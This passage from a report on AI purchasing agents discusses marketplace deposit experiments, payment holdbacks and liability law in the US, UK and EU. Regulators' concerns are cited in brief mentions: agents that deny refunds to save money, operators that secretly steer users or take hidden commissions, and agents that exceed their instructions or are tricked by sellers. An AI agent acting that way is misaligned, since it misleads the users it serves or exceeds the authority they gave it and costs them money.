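In a second version of their market, Lei and colleagues let sellers back a claim of good quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. A seller caught this way loses the deposit, so a $6 profit from cheating becomes a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly once *p* exceeds one in four.

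| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

These averages cover only five runs, but the difference in buyers' benefit is large compared with the variation between runs. The simulation also made disputes unusually easy, because a challenge always revealed the truth.

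Because deposits are voluntary, a dishonest seller does best by not offering one. Deposits therefore protect buyers only if their agents reject claims of good quality that aren't backed by a deposit. An operator could enforce this with a simple rule. Deposits were also less effective when the researchers told sellers that competitors had cut their prices. Fraudulent sales then averaged 8.0 per run with deposits and 9.8 without, too small a difference to mean much.

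A holdback also doesn't cover defects that appear after it ends, such as a battery that fails months later. A two-week holdback would have covered most refunds in E-Commerce Bench, where customers returned defective goods within three to seven days.

#### What delay costs an honest seller

A shop that buys goods for $9,000 a month and sells them for $10,000 makes a $1,000 profit. Holding every payment for two weeks keeps about $4,700 from the shop at any time, including about $4,200 it has already spent on stock. If it borrows that $4,200 at 20% a year, it pays $70 a month in interest, or 7% of its profit. A large retailer can usually borrow at a lower rate, so the same rule costs it less per dollar withheld.

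Deposits can be an even heavier burden. Each seller in the simulation has $18 to spend per round. If the $8 deposit comes out of that budget, one good product ties up $12, and the remaining $6 pays for three poor ones. If all products are labelled honestly, these four earn $7, while spending the full $18 on nine poor ones earns $9. A deposit meant to reward quality could therefore push a seller with little cash towards selling poor goods. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of selling good products shrinks if deposits come out of the same budget.

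A marketplace can hold back only part of the payment, or release the payment sooner to sellers with a long record. Earlier release brings back the exit problem, because a seller who plans to leave can build a good record first.

Conditional payment can also help small suppliers. In its consultation *Modernising payment services regulation* (2026), HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, gives the example of a smart contract, a program that pays automatically when a condition is met. The contract could pay a supplier as soon as the buyer signs for the goods, so the supplier would no longer have to send an invoice and wait. But a signature, like a warehouse count, doesn't show whether the goods have hidden defects.

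Buyers can also abuse refunds. Unlike a returned jacket, data can be copied and kept after the buyer gets its money back. A marketplace that stores each tool's output can at least check whether it included the requested field. Even so, the evidence from human markets favours buyer protection. Lei and colleagues cite a 2016 study of eBay as evidence that enforced protection can leave a market better off than ratings alone.

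### Who bears the loss in law?

If an agent buys a jacket that the seller falsely describes as waterproof, the user might try to recover the money from the seller, the bank or card company, or the agent's operator. Different rules apply to each.

#### The United States

Regulation E is the main rule for debit cards and bank transfers. It limits consumers' losses from unauthorised payments, but a payment by an agent usually counts as authorised. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a legal briefing, the law presumes authorisation if the consumer gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent then did something the consumer never intended. Goodwin considers the dispute between user and bank largely settled, except where the user had told the bank that the agent no longer had permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. It considers disputes between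 the user and the company whose agent made the payment to be the main area of uncertainty.

Some lawyers think banks are at risk. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned that purchases by agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same regulation. The Consumer Bankers Association says existing protections have an "uncertain application" to such payments. Chargeflow (2026), which handles payment disputes for merchants, found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the US consumer finance regulator as of November.

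Credit cards give users a better chance of getting their money back. The law typically limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), but that limit may not help either. A payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had "apparent authority", which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. However, cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, Goodwin notes. The buyer of the leaky jacket can dispute the purchase on this ground, because the seller promised something else. A user has a weaker case if the seller described the jacket correctly and the agent simply chose the wrong one.

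Card companies can offer more protection than the law requires. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that banks treat agents' purchases as the customer's responsibility and that American Express was the only card provider to cover incorrect purchases by AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, considers companies liable for what their autonomous agents do to consumers, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. A seller can't escape a charge of deception by blaming the model that wrote the listing. In September, the FTC's chairman said this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, Chargeflow reported.

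An operator that secretly steers its users might also break existing law. The FTC argues in a proposed policy statement that AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes. The same reasoning could apply to undisclosed commissions, though the proposal is not about shopping.

#### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for the AI agents they use just as they are for their employees, even if another company built the agent. Breaking consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and an order to compensate customers. Businesses must also make sure that an agent handling refunds respects customers' legal rights, so a company risks a penalty if its agent denies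 refunds to save money.

The same guidance covers services that search for deals on a customer's behalf. They should disclose how much of the market they searched, how they rank the results and what links they have with suppliers. In a companion paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA considers the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" and concludes that an agent that steers or misleads consumers against their economic interests is probably breaking the law. This conclusion applies most directly to an operator that takes hidden commissions, and it is less clear how it applies to an honest operator whose agent acted on a seller's lie.

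UK payment law is less settled. The law firm Pinsent Masons sees the core question as when a payment exceeds the authority the payer gave. The answer depends on how the rules on consent, card or account terms, and unauthorised payments interact. The firm also finds it unclear whether the consumer, the agent's developer or someone else is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises payment companies, said in March that it would consider whether agents' payments need new rules (Payment Expert, 2026). *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation open until 6 October, covered whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating. According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the government's plan for AI in finance describes uncertainty about liability as a material barrier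 to adoption.

EU payment law has a similar gap. It recognises commercial agents who act for a payer or a seller but does not provide for AI in that role, according to the law firm Ashurst. Ashurst also questions whether an operator whose agent starts bank transfers would need a licence as a payment provider.

Many of these protections cover only consumers. A company whose agent buys a useless data tool will mostly have to rely on its contract with the vendor and on the marketplace's refund policy.

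### Where should the loss fall?

When a seller has lied, it is the obvious party to hold liable, because it knew the truth and received the money. But making it refund only the buyers who complain is not enough, because if one buyer in ten notices a false claim, the seller keeps the money from the other nine. To remove the gain, the penalty would have to be about ten times what the seller earned from each buyer who noticed. A fine based on turnover can achieve that against an established company, but not against a vendor that has closed its account and disappeared.

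Marketplaces can check identities, hold deposits and notice patterns across thousands of 1.5-cent purchases that no single buyer would bother to pursue. The main argument for making them pay for fraud when the seller can't is that it gives them a good reason to do all three. They would probably also charge higher fees and reject some honest newcomers, and they would have to compensate buyers for some lies they had no practical way of detecting.

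The operator chooses the model and is better placed than any user to find and fix its weaknesses. It may also earn a fee on the purchase. But a dishonest seller will sometimes deceive even a perfect agent. An operator that has to cover the resulting losses is in effect selling insurance, which users would pay for.

Users decide what to ask for and how much to risk. If somebody else always paid for bad purchases, users would have less reason to set a sensible limit, and some would claim that their agent had misunderstood them. But a user usually hasn't seen the listings the agent rejected and can't inspect the model.

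A reasonable rule would hold the seller liable for false claims, or the marketplace if the seller has disappeared. The operator would pay when its agent ignored an instruction or fell for a trick that the operator should have tested for. The user would bear the cost of a purchase that matched both the instruction and the description. To apply this rule, an investigator needs the description shown at the time of sale. Sellers in the tool market rewrote their descriptions every round, so the marketplace would have to keep a dated copy of each version.
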